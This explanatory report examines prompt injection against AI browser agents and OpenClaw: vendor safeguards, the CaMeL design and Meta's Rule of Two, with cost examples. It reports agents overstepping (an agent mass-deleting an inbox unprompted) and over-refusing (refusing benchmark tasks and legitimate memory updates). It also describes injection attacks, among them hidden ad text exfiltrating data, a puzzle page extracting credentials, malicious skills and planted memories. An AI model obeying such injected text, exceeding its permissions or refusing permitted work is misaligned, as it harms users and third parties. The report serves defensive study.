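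Confirmation steps take less time, but they work only if people read them. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) cites earlier research showing that users do not reliably notice warnings and that frequent permission requests make them less careful. Adding more confirmations can therefore make each one less protective.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was making the agent more useful for work that exposes it to injections. In February 2026 it reduced what it called the agent's "laziness", so that the agent would persist with jobs such as extracting tasks from hundreds of emails. Reading 300 messages gives strangers many more chances to hijack an agent than reading three, even if the user words the request as carefully as OpenAI advises.

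### After Atlas

Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its launch. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* told users that the agent was moving into the company's other products and did not mention prompt injection as a reason. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) likewise describes a reshuffle, in which OpenAI cut side projects and combined its tools in one desktop application. The closure is therefore not evidence that injection made browser agents unsellable.

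The replacements can do more than Atlas could. The ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser that supports downloads and several tabs. It keeps its sign-ins separate from Chrome's and asks before using a new website unless the user has chosen a looser setting. An extension lets the agent work in accounts that are already open in Chrome. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* documentation, the agent asks about each new website, and the user can allow it for the current chat, allow it permanently or refuse. The user must also approve access to browsing history each time.

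ChatGPT also has a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it can keep working after users close their laptop or turn off their phone, and it pauses when it needs a sign-in or a confirmation. This saves the time users spent supervising the agent in Watch Mode, but nobody is watching when it reads a malicious page. Because the cloud browser is separate from the user's own, an attack can do less damage at first. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that a second model checks each sign-in request for signs of phishing and that the agent never sees the password. However, the browser keeps the cookies, so a later task can start already signed in to the account.

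Companies can set their own limits. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes policies that administrators can apply to everyone or to selected groups. The wholesaler could let its buyers use the browser agent but not its bookkeeper, who has access to the bank.

Users of the Chrome extension can also tell it to stop asking about websites. OpenAI marks that setting "Elevated Risk", a label it introduced in February 2026 for features whose dangers the industry has not fully addressed. It offers features with this label "outside of the standard representations and warranties" that cover its generally available services. A warranty is a promise about a product that gives the customer a claim if it is false. A company that turns off the confirmations to save its staff time therefore gives up some of its legal protection against OpenAI as well as a safeguard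 against attackers. Outsiders such as the wholesaler's customers never agreed to those terms, so their claims would depend on other law.

### Anthropic's staged release

Anthropic started with far fewer users, releasing its Chrome extension, now called Claude in Chrome, to 1,000 Max plan subscribers and opening a waiting list for others. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s new Claude extension runs in Google Chrome* reports that safeguards had cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, and that the extension blocked financial sites by default.

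In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers and publicly linked the timing to prompt injection, saying that improvements in the model's resistance had "informed our decision". By November 2026 every paid plan included the extension, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* put the attack success rate below 0.08% with Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic measured that rate on an internal test built from attack techniques known to be effective. It does not say whether the test matched the pilot's, so the fall from 11.2% may not be a like-for-like comparison.

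Anthropic also relaxed its restrictions as the reported rates fell. Claude can now open financial sites with the user's permission, whereas previously they were blocked. The newer side panel defaults to "Automatically approve", a setting in which Claude screens its own actions for risk and the user sees only those that the screening stops or flags. Users can choose to approve every action themselves instead, which means more interruptions.

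The advice to users remains much stricter than the defaults. Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents or open work accounts with sensitive company data, and it recommends a separate browser profile with no access to such accounts. An office worker who followed this advice could delegate little of their work. Anthropic also tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser "on your behalf", including purchases and messages. It doesn't say whether that includes a purchase that an attacker ordered, which a user could argue was made on the attacker's behalf.

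### Google's safeguards in Chrome

Google relied more on the browser around the model. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. The critic receives a description of the action but none of the web page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. It also has less information about the task than the agent, and could presumably approve a harmful action that looks like a normal part of the task.

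Chrome also restricts which sites the agent can use. For each task, a component that does not read web content decides which sites are relevant. One list covers sites the agent may read, and another covers sites where it may also click and type. If a user is shopping for ingredients, the agent might read a recipe site and fill a basket on a grocer's site, while an open webmail account stays off both lists. Google first shipped a simpler version with only the second list, and Parker expected to adjust it to reduce unnecessary friction.

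The user has to confirm before the agent opens a banking or medical site, or signs in with a saved password. Chrome identifies banking and medical sites from a fixed list, so an injection cannot make it skip the confirmation for those sites. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause". Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for breaching these boundaries, compared with the $1,337 it paid Guan for the flaw in its coding agent.

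### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's strictest protection, turns off ChatGPT's Agent Mode. It also turns off or limits live web access, images in answers, Deep Research, connections to live outside services and file downloads. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting in February for enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and in June the company began extending it to personal accounts and smaller businesses. ChatGPT can still read web pages, but only from copies that OpenAI has already stored, so its page requests never reach an attacker's server.

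Most of these restrictions target the third part of the lethal trifecta, a way to send data out. An EchoLeak-style attack that hid data in an image address would fail because ChatGPT would not load the image. Malicious text in a stored page could still distort an answer. Unlike training a model to ask before acting, the restrictions are deterministic, because ordinary software applies them the same way whatever the model has read. OpenAI says it disables some features entirely because it cannot give strong deterministic guarantees for them. None of these vendors has come closer to withdrawing a feature because of injection, and the change affects only people who turn the mode on.

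OpenAI says most users do not need Lockdown Mode, which is intended for people such as executives and security teams. It acknowledges in its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, that the protection comes "at the expense of" useful features. Administrators can restore particular apps, or particular actions within them, for staff who need them, but the deployer has to judge whether each exception reopens a route for data to leave.

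### The same-origin policy

Browsers had to contain malicious websites long before agents existed. Their main rule for doing so, the same-origin policy, dates from 1995. It prevents a page from one origin (roughly a website's address, such as bank.com) from reading or changing a page from another. Someone can therefore have a bank account open in one tab and a malicious site in the next, and the malicious site can't see the balance. The rule also applies within a page. Many pages display another site in a frame, often to show an advertisement, and the advertisement can't read the page around it.

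A person can get around the policy by copying an account number from one tab and pasting it into another. An agent that sees what its user sees can do the same, and an attacker can instruct it to. Suppose a webmail page contains a malicious advertisement, and the user asks the agent to summarise the page. Hidden text in the advertisement tells the agent to put the summary into a form that is automatically submitted to the attacker, so the agent moves data between the two sites even though the browser keeps them apart as designed.

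Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven browser agents for this weakness in January and February 2026. Four of them read the contents of frames from other sites: Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Perplexity's Comet. The researchers completed the theft only on Atlas, where it worked both from the outer page to the frame and from the frame to the outer page. In the other three, they found the conditions for the attack but no working injection. They deliberately kept their attempts simple and expect that better ones would succeed.

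The same four agents could also type into a page when the user asked, and two of them, Atlas and Claude for Chrome, could read passwords that the screen showed as dots. The other three, in Brave, Edge and Firefox, could neither type nor read frames. Edge's agent freely read other open tabs but could not act on what it found there. Firefox's agent was the safest and most limited because it received the text of a page only when the user clicked a button to summarise it.

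The study also found that some agents mixed up information from different sites in their memory, which is a risk even without prompt injection. An agent that had read a fake bank page might later give the user the fake page's phone number as the bank's own.

These results describe versions from early 2026, and Atlas no longer exists. They also raise a question about Google's design. Parker had explained that the model would not see frames from unapproved sites, but about two months later Chrome with Gemini read frames from other sites. The researchers may have tested the simpler first version. Microsoft helped fund the work through gifts, and its Edge browser was among the safer ones, but Firefox and Brave did as well or better.

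Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively to the report. OpenAI declined it because it did not include a full injection attack from start to finish. Anthropic and Firefox did not reply. The University of Washington lists Perplexity as having declined too, but according to the paper it did not reply. In giving its reason, OpenAI treated the injection as the flaw to fix, whereas the researchers were asking how much damage an injection could do once it got through. In their view, if an agent can cross between sites, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection.

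Kohlbrenner concluded that browser agents "aren't ready for the public", and the paper recommends that users avoid them for now. The research firm Gartner had already advised companies to block AI browsers. Others want to rebuild the barrier between sites inside the agent. In January, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) urged developers to extend the same-origin policy to agents. Trail of Bits did not name the products it had broken into, because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took up the same idea in June. Any such barrier has to allow for tasks that involve two sites, such as copying a delivery address from an email into an order form.

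### Are injections like scams?

OpenAI is right that prompt injection, like scams, has no complete fix. Banks and police have never eliminated fraud, and people still shop online because the losses stay tolerable. But an injection that works on one copy of a model may work on all of them, because the copies are identical. A scam has to fool people one at a time, and people differ in how they respond, with most recipients of a fraudulent email deleting it.

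In June 2026 the browser security company LayerX published evidence that the same trick can also work on different vendors' products. It built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once an agent had stopped applying normal rules, the page instructed it to open another address and copy the text there. The address led to the user's private code repository on GitHub, and the text was login credentials. All six products tested copied and handed over the credentials: Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and three smaller browsers, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma.

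The demonstration has limits. The user had to visit the malicious page and ask the agent to play the game, and the credentials were harmless test data. LayerX, which sells protection against such attacks, did not report how often the trick failed. It also did not name the models behind the smaller browsers, some of which may share a model. Still, all six agents continued past the request for a work password, at which a person would probably have stopped.

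Vendors also control their agents centrally, so they can retrain an agent and replace every copy, as OpenAI did with the Atlas agent. Nobody can do the same for the people whom scams target. Willison was sceptical of most of Stuckey's measures but liked this one, because a company that monitors all its users can spot a new attack early and block it for everyone.

The total loss then depends heavily on how quickly the vendor acts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has five million users, that one in 10,000 of them encounters a malicious page each day, and that the injection always works and costs each victim $200. That makes 500 victims a day. The loss is $200,000 if the vendor stops the attack after two days and $6 million if it takes 60 days.

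LayerX reported the trick to most of the vendors in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the vendors' responses as of June. OpenAI had fixed the problem in Atlas. Anthropic had attempted a fix, which LayerX said did not work. Perplexity had closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma had not answered.

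## CaMeL and the Rule of Two: what restricting an agent costs

A vendor that retrains its agent quickly can limit how far an attack spreads, but only after somebody notices the attack. Restricting what the agent can do also limits the damage from unnoticed attacks, but it prevents some useful work. Two proposals from 2025 restrict agents in different ways. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* is a checklist for deciding which permissions an agent should lose. CaMeL, from researchers at Google DeepMind, is a way of building an agent so that the text it reads cannot add actions to its plan.

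### The Rule of Two

Meta published the rule in October 2025. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work unsupervised. A person or another reliable check has to approve its actions. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property also covers payments and deletions.

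The wholesaler's email agent has all three properties. Meta uses a similar assistant as an example, and each way of bringing it within the rule has a different drawback. An agent that reads only messages from trusted senders misses enquiries from new customers, and a colleague could still expose it to hidden text by forwarding a stranger's email. Without access to the customer files, the agent can answer only general questions. If it can write only to approved recipients, or if a person checks each draft, new customers have to wait for a member of staff.

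For a coding agent that works on a company's internal systems, Meta would give up untrusted input. Software filters everything the agent reads by author, and people review material the filter wrongly excludes. Such an agent can work on the company's own code but not on problem reports from the public, which were the Cline agent's whole job. The Cline case also shows that sensitive access can be hard to recognise. A maintainer filling in the checklist might have said the agent had none, yet the shared cache gave it a path to the publishing tokens.

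A shopping agent has to read sellers' pages, and it needs a delivery address and a means of payment to buy anything. Meta's closest example is a travel assistant that asks the user to confirm every booking or payment. The assistant opens only URLs supplied by trusted sources, because a URL written by the agent could carry stolen data, as in EchoLeak. A deployer could also split the job between two sessions, so that one compares products without access to any account and a new one buys the chosen item. The second session should receive little more than a product number and a price, since a copied product description could contain an injection.

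Meta does not present the rule as protection against the agent's own mistakes, or against lesser effects of an injection such as a false statement in an answer. Some restrictions help with mistakes anyway. For example, an agent that cannot send email cannot accidentally email the wrong price list. A deployer that counts only the attacks a restriction prevents will therefore undervalue it.

### How CaMeL works

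CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", can leave an agent with all three properties. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explained the design, which builds on a two-model arrangement he proposed in 2023. Suppose the wholesaler's manager asks the agent to find a haulier's address in the latest email and send the haulier a reminder about tomorrow's delivery.

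1. A privileged model receives the manager's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python: fetch the email, extract the address, send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it where the privileged model cannot see it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
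4. The interpreter tags every piece of data with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. The address inherits the tags of the email it came from.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the policy allows email only to trusted recipients and this address is not one of them, the interpreter can ask the manager to approve the message.

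Willison's original design had no equivalent of the last two steps. Hidden text in the email could have caused the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, and the program, running as planned, would have sent the message there.

### What CaMeL guarantees

The central guarantee is that outside text cannot add an action to the program. Computer scientists call this control-flow integrity. If the manager asks for replies to delivery enquiries, the program contains steps for looking up delivery times and sending a reply. It has no step for attaching a price list, and a hidden paragraph cannot add one.

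If the manager instead asks the agent to send each customer whatever document they request, the program has to let the email determine which document it sends. The stranger can then ask for the price list, and only a policy on who may read that file will stop the agent from sending it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) sorted 144 combinations of banking task and attack by whether the attack could succeed within a legitimate plan. In 97, the attack needed an action that the user's task would not normally include, so planning in advance was generally enough to stop it. The other 47 could succeed within a legitimate plan.

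Planning in advance can also fail if the plan lets the text an agent reads decide what the agent does. With policies switched off, two attacks succeeded, one against each of the two models tested. Both occurred on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model had written a program that accepted a command for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could operate the tools.

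Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's data tracking. In a simplified example, a program first labels a customer rich, then removes the label only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that step, and CaMeL does not record that the label now reveals something about the balance. An outsider would probably struggle to exploit this because they do not write the program. Still, CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is complete.

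The guarantee also does not ensure that an answer is true. A malicious email can still distort the quarantined model's summary of it, and a manager who acts on the summary may lose money even though the agent followed its plan.

### Unfinished tasks and computing costs

AgentDojo, a standard test of agents' resistance to injection, has 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, banking, Slack messages and travel. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided these tasks among small teams of agents and measured how many the teams completed when nobody attacked them. The middle column shows the results when every agent used CaMeL, and the last column shows the results for multi-CaMeL, an extended version that also controls what the agents pass to one another.

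| Model | Undefended | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |

The figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 tasks. The model refused the other 52, possibly because it associated the test environment with attacks. The margins of error are roughly 7 to 11 points, but the older models clearly lost far more than the newer ones.

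These runs used no data policies, so they leave out part of the drop in task completion. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, it completed 66.7% without policies and 37.5% with them. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in a full run of AgentDojo but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the SecureClaw system. Both teams were promoting rivals to CaMeL, and the banking percentages have margins of error of more than 20 points. Still, policies plausibly reduce task completion, since a policy that blocks suspicious transfers will block some legitimate ones.

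An agent can have a low attack success rate because it does very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined CaMeL's runs with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and found that the agent usually retrieved the information it needed but stopped before doing what the user had asked, so both the attack and the user's task failed.

CaMeL's extra computing costs less than the work it leaves unfinished. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task, using GPT-4o. If the wholesaler spends a cent on computing for each of 10,000 emails a month, CaMeL would raise its monthly bill from $100 to about $280. Paying a clerk to finish even a tenth of those emails by hand would cost much more than the additional $180.

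### Successors in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues built multi-CaMeL because protecting each agent separately does not protect a team of agents. In their demonstration, one agent read a database of job applicants that contained an injection. A coordinating agent then passed a summary to a third agent and asked it to send the summary to a colleague. The third agent treated the whole message as an instruction from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels, much like a parameterised database query, and no attack succeeded against it in their tests.

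Other successors to CaMeL try to complete more of the tasks that its restrictions block. Garby and colleagues' agent, RANDORI, lets the planning model approve certain uses of untrusted data before it has seen any. The agent also tests its program in an artificial environment, so it can correct errors without touching the real account. Running on GPT-5.2 with protections on, RANDORI completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks were on a task in which the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, which the attacker had replaced.

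*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) lets the agent read something and then decide what to do next, which CaMeL does not, but the agent's privileges drop to those of the least trusted source it has read. With policies on, the system completed roughly twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL. Garby and colleagues report a much smaller lead, eight tasks to seven out of 21, for what appears to be an earlier version.

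*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) has the agent write programs in Scala, and the compiler rejects any that could send classified data to the wrong place. No secrets leaked in 262 trials with two models. Without that protection, the weaker model leaked secrets in 11 of its 131 trials, three times through injections and eight times because a user asked for the secrets. The agents completed slightly more customer-service tasks than with ordinary tools, while one model's score on a coding test fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. These task results mostly reflect the effect of writing programs in Scala, so they do not show how much work a strict data policy would have blocked.

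Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the planning model has to plan for pages it will never see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) generated plans for such agents that had about 40 branches on average, compared with four for AgentDojo. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed undefended, the protected version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. Achieving the 57% rate in practice would require somebody to tell which attempt worked.

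The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one. Fides, a similar Microsoft design that calls the planning model at every step, used 29.6 times as many. Neither design stops an attacker from exploiting a branch that is already in the plan. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its plan included closing such notices. A policy could not easily forbid this, because the interpreter can't tell what a click at given coordinates will open.

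### Which tasks lose the most

Restrictions hurt an agent's performance most when it has to read something to find out what needs doing. Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined arose because the program's plan was fixed before it had seen the data. An undefended agent that finds an unexpected result can call another tool, whereas a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its program. In some runs, one agent could not find the requested records and returned similar ones, and the program continued without detecting the substitution.

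The wholesaler could therefore restrict the agent on some jobs with little loss of usefulness. Summarising the day's messages or emailing a weekly stock report to the same five people follows a predictable sequence. The steps in handling a complaint are harder to predict, because the customer's message determines whether the agent should check a delivery, issue a refund or contact a supplier. Paying invoices follows predictable steps, but the amount and the bank account, which an attacker would want to change, come from a document that an outsider wrote.

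### A monthly comparison of permissions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wholesaler's agent handles 10,000 emails a month and saves $5,000 in staff time. Five of the emails are hostile and 1% of attacks succeed, so the wholesaler should expect 0.05 hijacks a month, or one every 20 months. With full permissions, a hijack costs $200,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × $200,000, or $10,000 a month, so the agent loses the wholesaler $5,000 a month on net.

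Suppose the wholesaler removes the agent's ability to send anything out. The agent sorts messages and finds the relevant documents, and staff write the replies. The saving falls to $4,000, but a hijack now costs $5,000, perhaps to undo misfiled orders. The expected loss is $250, so the net value is $3,750. That is $8,750 higher than before, even though the wholesaler gave up $1,000 of savings.

The ranking depends on the assumptions:

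| Assumption changed | Net value, full permissions | Net value, no sending |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$5,000 | $3,750 |
| 0.08% of attacks succeed | $4,200 | $3,980 |
| 0.08% succeed, but 50 emails are hostile | −$3,000 | $3,800 |
| A hijack with full permissions costs $20,000 | $4,000 | $3,750 |
| The restricted agent has an overlooked way to send data out | −$5,000 | −$6,000 |
| The wholesaler bears a tenth of any loss | $4,000 | $3,975 |

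With five hostile emails, the two options are equally good when about 0.1% of attacks succeed. Full permissions are worth more below that rate, but only by up to the $1,000 of extra savings, while the loss at higher rates can exceed $1,000. The wholesaler controls neither the success rate nor the number of hostile emails, which matters just as much.

If the restrictions overlook a way for data to get out, the restricted agent is the worse choice, because the wholesaler has given up $1,000 of savings and still faces the $200,000 loss. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, could not send email, but the EchoLeak attack got data out through an image.

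The last row shows why liability matters. If customers and suppliers bear nine-tenths of any loss, the wholesaler is $25 a month better off with full permissions, even though these impose an expected loss of $9,000 a month on everyone else. Full permissions are the worse choice once everyone's losses are counted.

Expected values also don't show how much losses vary from year to year. At a 1% success rate, the wholesaler has about a 55% chance of going a year without a hijack. It would then have saved $60,000 and might conclude that granting full permissions was right. An owner who could not survive a $200,000 loss should restrict the agent even at success rates somewhat below 0.1%.

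### Confirmation steps and approval fatigue

The wholesaler could require a person to approve each reply instead of removing the agent's ability to send email. Suppose the agent writes 2,000 replies a month and each check takes 15 seconds. At $30 an hour, the checks cost $250, which leaves a saving of $4,750. If the reviewer catches 90% of hijacks before any harm occurs, the expected loss is $1,000 and the net value is $3,750, the same as if the agent couldn't send email. If the reviewer catches only half, the expected loss is $5,000 and the net value is −$250.

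The reviewer would find it hard to stay attentive, because one hijack every 20 months means about 40,000 harmless replies for each harmful one. Approving replies without reading them saves time every day and almost never has a visible consequence. Willison notes that tiredness can lead even experts to make mistakes, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

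Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) also warns that some approval steps may create an "illusion of oversight", and that checking every output becomes impractical when several agents work in parallel. Neither gives figures for how often users approve requests. An approval rate alone would be hard to interpret, because even a perfectly attentive reviewer at the wholesaler would approve more than 99.99% of replies. A better test would be to plant some harmful requests and count how many the reviewer stops.

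People also approve requests they cannot understand. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a coding agent asking permission to run a long command that changes a directory, edits a setting, runs a test script and saves its output. The user wants to know which files the agent may alter, but working that out from the command takes skill and time. They also cite a March 2026 bug report that said Claude Code checked only the first of several chained commands against its list of forbidden ones. A dangerous command later in the chain might then never trigger a request for approval.

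Asking the reviewer less often can therefore make each request more effective. CaMeL's tags could identify replies that contain anything from the customer files, whether attached or pasted into the text. If there are 100 of these a month and the reviewer spends a minute on each, the checks cost $50. If the reviewer then caught 95% of hijacks, the net value would be $4,450, higher than any other option at a 1% success rate. This assumes that every serious hijack involves the customer files, so an agent that could also make payments would need a separate check for payments.

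### Which precautions belong to the vendor and which to the deployer

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes agent security as a shared responsibility. Developers should defend the model against injections and help others build safeguards. Deployers should isolate the agent, give it only the access it needs, watch for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keep logs for investigations. Users decide what to use an agent for and how much to trust it. Websites and merchants may be able to check what an agent is authorised to do.

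OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also gives the customer's security team a large role. A valid password or token may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there, so the team has to verify whom the agent is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted bounds. Developers have an interest in assigning such duties to their customers, but some do belong with the customer, because only the wholesaler knows which of its own customers may see which prices.

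One vendor, however, can build the software that enforces those decisions once for everyone. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* puts the reusable part of its system at about 1,000 lines of code, with a few hundred more for each new area of work, such as airline bookings. Thousands of deployers could share that code, including small businesses, few of which could write it themselves. Under the least-cost-avoider principle, the vendor should supply the interpreter and safe default settings, and the deployer should specify which data and recipients are sensitive.

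Even that leaves deployers with the difficult job of setting security policies. Willison doubts that ordinary users can write good ones, and says that after two decades in the field he still has trouble with Amazon's cloud permission system. A vendor that offers hundreds of settings and no sensible defaults leaves this work to its customers without helping them do it well.

### Do better models make strict limits unnecessary?

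The case for relaxing the limits is that models increasingly resist injections by themselves. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL. Adding CaMeL therefore prevented no attacks on that model, and the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell by 13 percentage points. A deployer looking only at those results would leave CaMeL off. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it loosened the restrictions on its Chrome extension as reported attack success rates fell.

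Peters-Gill and colleagues themselves warn against reading that zero as general robustness, because stronger attackers adapt to the model. Zhou and colleagues note that an automated attacker built by OpenAI consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. Four recent models had resisted all 105 standard attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks without any policies, so to test what happens after a model has been fooled, they made the part of their own system that reads outside text obey the attacker. Up to 42% of the attacks then succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. But the agents completed far fewer of their users' tasks with policies on. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 351 out of 735, down from 523.

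That experiment assumes the first stage of the attack has already worked, so it measures how much damage a hijack can do, not how likely one is. The wholesaler needs both numbers, because full permissions can be worth more than restricted ones if hijacks become rare enough, even though each hijack remains just as harmful.

However, better models also lose less performance when restricted. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL reduced task completion by about 40 points for GPT-4.1, about 13 for GPT-5.5, and about 7 for Fable 5 on the tasks it accepted. If such improvements cut the wholesaler's monthly cost of restriction from $1,000 to $200, full permissions would become the better choice only when the attack success rate fell below about 0.02%, instead of 0.1%.

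## OpenClaw and how companies decide which agents to allow

The wholesaler could choose its agent's permissions in advance, but an employee can install OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent, without asking anyone. It starts with nearly all of its user's permissions. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, at first under other names, and by early February 2026 large companies were banning it.

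### How OpenClaw spread

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, relies on an AI model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and receives instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), explains that OpenClaw can by default open any file its user can, including those that hold its own access tokens. It keeps a memory between sessions and can install add-ons called skills. Once it reads a stranger's email, it meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, and it can also run code.

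Those permissions were much of OpenClaw's attraction. "The only rule is that it has no rules," Ben Seri of the security company Zafran told Fortune (2026) in February. In March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install it on their laptops (Fortune, 2026). Chinese cloud companies launched their own versions, and local governments offered grants to startups that built on OpenClaw. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 220,000 deployed instances.

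OpenClaw began as a hobby project, and IMDA notes that it was released without extensive security testing. By late April, a public tracker listed more than 400 vulnerabilities in it, including over 100 rated high and over ten rated critical. The count may be large partly because OpenClaw is open source and fixes its flaws in public, whereas Anthropic, Google and GitHub published no advisories for the flaws Guan found.

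### Planted memories

Because OpenClaw has a memory, an injected instruction can still affect it after the message that carried it has been processed. IMDA describes an attacker who plants two instructions separately. The first is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and the second is to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks reasonable on its own, and nothing happens until the owner next asks for a financial report.

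Wang and colleagues tested planted instructions on a live copy of OpenClaw connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and a computer's files. In one session they planted a false memory, altered the agent's notes about its owner and its own rules, or installed a malicious skill. Later they sent a prompt that could trigger a harmful action, such as refunding a payment or deleting files. They counted a success only if the agent acted without asking first.

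When nothing was planted, the four tested models carried out the harmful action in 24.6% of cases on average. The rate rose to 74.4% with a false memory, 68.3% with a malicious skill and 64.3% with altered notes. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant, but its rate still rose from 10.0% to an average of 44.2%. These figures may overstate the danger from a stranger's email, because the prompts arrived over Telegram, which the agent's owner would normally use.

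The team then told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or notes. The share of planted changes that got through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, but the share of legitimate updates also fell, from 100% to about 6%. The models refused nearly every change, whether planted or legitimate. An owner who wants the agent to learn would have to approve its updates one by one.

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge with a more reassuring result. Anyone could email an OpenClaw assistant and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secrets never leaked. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against obeying instructions in emails.

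The agent in the challenge also had instructions not to reply, which attackers had to overcome before they could learn anything. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise. The wholesaler's agent has to answer strangers and would rarely get such a clear sign of an attack. The challenge also cost Irarrázaval more than $500 in model fees, or about eight cents an email, so even failed attacks cost the owner money.

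### Malicious skills

Users and agents can download skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. SC Media reported that the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills there at the start of February and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to belong to a single campaign. By 16 February, Koi's count had reached 824, according to IMDA. Some of the malicious skills were disguised as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers and installed a program that steals data from Macs.

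ClawHub responded by scanning skills for malware, but Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research arm, found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked between February and May. One hid its payload in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, making it too large for many scanners to process. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks and owns Koi, so these findings come from companies with a commercial interest in the problem.

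Microsoft (2026) treats malicious skills and indirect injection as separate problems, but some skills combine features of both. Unit 42 found one that posed as a financial adviser. It instructed the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and always recommend them through links that could earn the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, and the agent's owner would see what looked like ordinary advice.

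The difference could matter after a loss. Nobody chooses to receive a malicious email, but somebody has to install a skill, so a company's lawyers would have to explain why an employee chose it or why the agent had permission to install it.

### An inbox deleted without an attacker

OpenClaw also started mass-deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* lists this among the product's "security snafus", but the agent did it without being attacked, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have prevented it.

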